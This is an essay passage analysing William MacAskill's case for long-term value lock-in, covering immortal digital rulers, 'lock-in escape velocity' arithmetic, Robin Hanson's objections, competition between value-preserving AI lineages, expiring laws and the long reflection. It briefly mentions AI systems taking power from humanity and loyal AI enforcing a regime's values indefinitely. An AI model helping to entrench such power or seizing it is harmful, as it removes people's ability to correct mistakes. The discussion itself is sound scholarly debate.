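In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that he had only Riedel's informal notes to support it. The 2022 paper is a much more thorough defence. It makes exact storage look easy, but its conclusion still depends on a solution to alignment.

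### Rulers who don't die

MacAskill thinks several other technologies could make control last. If Stalin could have copied his mind onto a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator might design citizens who sincerely approve of the regime, and would then not need to spy on them. C. S. Lewis would have called this tyranny, no matter how happy the citizens were.

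Even without a dictator, the same technology could stop values from changing. An old saying holds that science advances one funeral at a time, because young scientists accept ideas their elders never will. If moral progress works the same way, parents who design children to share their opinions could end it. People might also edit themselves. A religious zealot could make himself incapable of doubt, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to make their disgust at unpopular views permanent.

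Readers of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's short summary of the essay, doubted that these technologies would favour stability. One expected self-modification to work like faster evolution, in which people who fix their values lose to people who can still change. Another pointed out that people get bored and want novelty, and that settlements many light-years apart couldn't stay in close enough contact to remain alike. The point about distance is weaker than it looks, because each ship could carry a copy of the stored original, so settlements that couldn't talk to each other could still consult identical judges.

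MacAskill also expects fewer shocks. New inventions have often overturned old regimes, but a civilization that had already invented nearly everything would have few left to make. Conquest might also stop if defending a star system is much easier than attacking it. MacAskill and Guive Assadi suggest in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that it would be, because attackers would have to aim across light-years, and defenders could hide behind dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Whoever claimed a star system first could then keep it, though nobody can test this yet.

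A regime needn't have all these tools at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the regime has a 90% chance of surviving each of these doubling periods. It takes 27 periods to pass a billion years, so its chance of lasting that long is $0.9^{27}$, or about 6%. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. If the risk were instead 10% in every decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be about one in 38,000.

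The idea therefore works only if rulers can keep using their power to make the next period safer. Past rulers have sometimes done this for a while, but they had to rely on heirs, generals and officials who had their own ambitions. AI systems that stayed loyal would remove much of that risk, so alignment is again the crucial condition.

### What a third of the variance means

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humanity. He doesn't define the quantity, but its usual statistical meaning fits. Let $V$ be the value of the whole future. Its variance measures how widely $V$ could range, given what people know now. By 2100 some possibilities will be gone, and the range will probably be narrower. Nobody knows how much narrower, so the estimate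 averages over the different ways the century could go. If $I$ stands for everything people will know in 2100, the claim is

$$\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(V\mid I)\big]\approx\tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$$

For example, if the value of the future depended equally on three coin tosses, one of which happens this century, that toss would reduce the variance by exactly a third. But the variance would also fall by a third, on average, if there were a one-in-three chance that this century settled everything and a two-in-three chance that it settled nothing. We therefore can't infer from the estimate how likely a complete lock-in is. The estimate also sounds larger than it is, because the standard deviation, which measures the spread in ordinary units of value, falls by only about 18% in the coin example.

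Variance can also fall because people learn something. If astronomers discovered that aliens were certain to reach Earth in a million years, uncertainty about the future might drop a great deal without anyone having fixed anything. MacAskill gives no calculation for his figure, so it is best read as his judgement. Someone who doubts that AI systems could enforce a constitution for long should choose a much lower number. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Assadi put the chance of some lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction.

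### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson made his main objections in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), so they address MacAskill's book and not the later essay. He thinks MacAskill mixes up two ways values could stop changing. A power with stable values might take over the world and forbid change, or competition might continue until the fittest values had won.

Hanson argues that immortality isn't enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change. Software never dies of old age, but it also changes and decays. Immortal beings can also still compete, as do bacteria, which biologists once thought were immortal. A permanent lock-in would therefore require a power that kept its values stable and also won everywhere. Hanson thinks the only scenario that comes close is a single AI system suddenly outgrowing everyone else, which he finds unlikely.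 Even then, he expects the winner to meet alien rivals in about a billion years.

The comparison with firms and nations is weak, because they can't restore their founders from a backup. Software is a better comparison. A program from 1990 may be intact but useless because the machines around it have changed. A stored constitution could fail in a similar way, so Hanson's example supports the worry about interpretation.

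The claim that one power must win everywhere is too strong. AI systems could enforce a treaty that binds several powers, and if defence is much easier than attack, many small powers could each keep their own values. Alien rivals hardly matter to anyone deciding what to do now, because a regime that lasted a billion years, or about 33 million human generations, would be permanent for nearly everyone who lived under it.

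The remaining disagreement is about how suddenly power could become concentrated. MacAskill thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, will begin by 2035. He thinks even a small lead could then become decisive. Hanson expects many competitors to advance together, as they did in the industrial revolution. If Hanson is right, nobody will be able to impose a constitution on everyone else, and values will keep changing unless the competitors agree to stop the change.

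### When competition stops shaping values

Competition could stop changing values in two ways. First, one AI system might improve itself so quickly that nobody could challenge it. It would have to gain a large lead over all other systems and rewrite itself many times without changing its goals. Second, there might be many AI systems, each able to build successors that shared its values exactly. The strategy-stealing assumption would then hold, and the initial mix of values would persist.

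The third possibility is that competition never stops, because preventing value change takes resources, as Carlsmith pointed out. Suppose engineers invent a new kind of mind that is twice as productive. A system that will accept any capable heir can adopt the design at once, while a careful system spends years testing whether the new mind shares its values. Similarly, Britain lost most of its American colonies, but its language and law probably spread much further than if it had founded only colonies it was sure of keeping.

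Checking should be the greatest disadvantage when designs are new and much territory is unclaimed. Once technology has matured and every star system has an owner, those owners can reuse designs they have already tested, and rash expansion gains them little because no territory is left to claim. This supports MacAskill's view that a mature civilization could be very stable. But the values that became stable would be those that survived the earlier race, which may have favoured lineages that didn't much care what their descendants valued.

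Even within a singleton, departments and AI systems could compete for budgets and influence. A singleton that suppressed all this competition might become too rigid to notice its mistakes.

People could still influence later generations if competition continued. Human bodies still carry features that evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, although competition has never stopped. People might likewise pass on some of what they care about without being able to guarantee that any particular value survives. They would then do better to worry less about keeping their successors obedient and to create successors whose lives they would be glad about even after the successors' values had changed.

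### Fixing values now or letting them compete

The best argument for fixing values soon is that someone else may do it if decent people don't. But this can't show that fixing values would be good, because anyone could use the same argument to lock in whatever they already believe. MacAskill grants that leaving values open can look reckless, since a fascist regime might later take over permanently, but a fascist would reason the same way about liberal democracy.

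In practice, whoever controlled the most powerful AI systems would decide which values to fix. MacAskill thinks the people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic, and that they would seldom have to hear arguments against their views. Better founders could still be sincerely wrong, as Aristotle was about slavery, and the AI systems enforcing their decision would make the mistake very hard to correct. MacAskill would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in, but says that if some lock-in is unavoidable, people should try to make the values open-minded and exploratory (quoted in Eric Schliesser, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023).

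Safety alone can't justify a permanent lock-in, because the lock-in can do more harm than the disaster risk it removes. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from engineered diseases from 1% to zero, but would make the future permanently 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and freedom. Without that government, the expected value is 99% of what a safe and free future would offer, and with it, 95%. The government would be worth having only if the risk it removed were above 5%. MacAskill and Assadi made up these numbers for illustration.

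If people leave values to competition, nobody decides which values win. Property law and military defence might keep the competition peaceful, but only while someone enforces the law. This approach could fail if values like those of Carlsmith's locusts spread, or if a winner ends the competition. In 1209, for example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade to eliminate the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, according to MacAskill, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe.

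Hanson accepts that competition may eventually make values converge, but guesses that this would happen much faster if a central authority regulated it. He may be right if competitors stay roughly equal, but if one gets far ahead, unregulated competition could produce the central authority he fears.

### Keeping options open

MacAskill would rather delay permanent decisions. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he proposes a more limited version of Jefferson's idea, in which major new laws and institutions would expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. The main candidates for such limits are rules about the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space, because nobody yet knows what good rules would look like.

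Countries founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements. Talks on a permanent arrangement began five years later, and it took effect four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms made other countries more willing to join the United States.

Twenty years may be far too long if AI speeds up history, so MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of work. For example, a law could last until the world has used, in total, 20 times as much computing as it used in the law's first year. If computing use doubles annually, the law would expire during its fifth year.

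Under a scheme with an expiry date, the members decide again at each renewal, and courts or the members themselves enforce the deadline. This works only if power stays divided, because if one member becomes too strong in the meantime, the others can't make it give anything up.

MacAskill suggests several ways to keep power divided. Armies could buy AI systems from more than one company, and developers could train those systems to refuse to help with coups. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already make essential parts of the chip supply chain, and they could build more of it to strengthen their bargaining position. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview from February 2026, he favours a coalition of democracies over any single builder of superintelligence. The coalition's members would then have to bargain over decisions, and each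 could enforce the bargain by withholding something the others need.

This arrangement is fragile because every party might gain by breaking it. MacAskill argues that 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The average amount is the same in both cases, so his argument relies on people valuing each extra slice less than the one before. That is true of most people who want money or comfort, but someone who wants as many galaxies as possible devoted to one religion may be just as happy to gamble.

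The most ambitious way to keep options open is the "long reflection". The Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, defined it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilization works out what is ultimately of value before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to other star systems (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). MacAskill has suggested lengths from many centuries to a million years. In principle, everyone would decide by argument, and some institution would have to stop anyone who acted too soon.

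Hanson argues against a long reflection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He points out that many small choices, each easy to reverse, can add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to undo. The spread of farming was a change of this kind. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a much more intrusive government than preventing nuclear war would. People would also grow used to a static world and value it, and if ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could make it last forever.

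Felix Stocker reaches a similar conclusion in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. In a passage Hanson quotes, Stocker asks why people who could do philosophy together for 10,000 years would want to stop. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting material progress could weaken people's ability to reason and make moral progress. Abolition lends this some support, since it took a lost war to turn British unease about slavery into a campaign. A society where little happened might have fewer chances to discover its mistakes.

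The philosopher Toby Ord, who also supports a long reflection, wants only the "bare minimum" of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. That answers part of Hanson's objection, but such light rules wouldn't stop small changes from accumulating, so a long reflection probably can't have both light government and very little irreversible change.

### How much control openness needs

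All these proposals need someone with the power to stop people from closing off future options. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox". He thinks people must lock in some institutions and ideas, such as free speech and limits on how dominant one country can become, to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. He argues that doing nothing wouldn't avoid the problem, because followers of the ideologies with the strongest armies would eventually suppress the rest.

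Hanson replies that any power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself fix values, and complained in 2022 that MacAskill hadn't considered this risk. MacAskill has since acknowledged part of it. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that plans for a single country or project to lead AI development carry a "strong risk" of producing one extremely powerful body, which could become autocratic. He proposes spreading power within the leading country or among several democracies. This makes abuse less likely but also makes it harder for the leaders to act together when someone breaks the rules.

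MacAskill's answer works much better for narrow rules than for broad ones. He suggests that new space treaties could forbid claims outside the solar system without international agreement. Governments could enforce such a rule by watching launches, and it would hardly affect most people's lives. A ban on AI systems that enforce laws with no expiry date would need inspections of large data centres and armies. This is more intrusive, but far less so than stopping all irreversible change. Hanson allows that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times". Temporary rules about space and AI-enforced law fit that description, so he and MacAskill may disagree less about the next 20 years than about the far future.

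It is difficult to decide whether a ban on permanent laws should itself expire. If it must be renewed, a later majority can let it lapse and fix its own values permanently. A permanent ban prevents this, but it means the present generation has bound all later ones, though only by denying them the power to bind their successors. Germany's unamendable clause is similar, since it stops voters from abolishing the democracy that lets later voters disagree. A permanent ban seems easier to justify than other permanent laws because it leaves later generations free to change everything else. But someone would have to interpret and enforce it, and they would need oversight for as long as the ban lasted.
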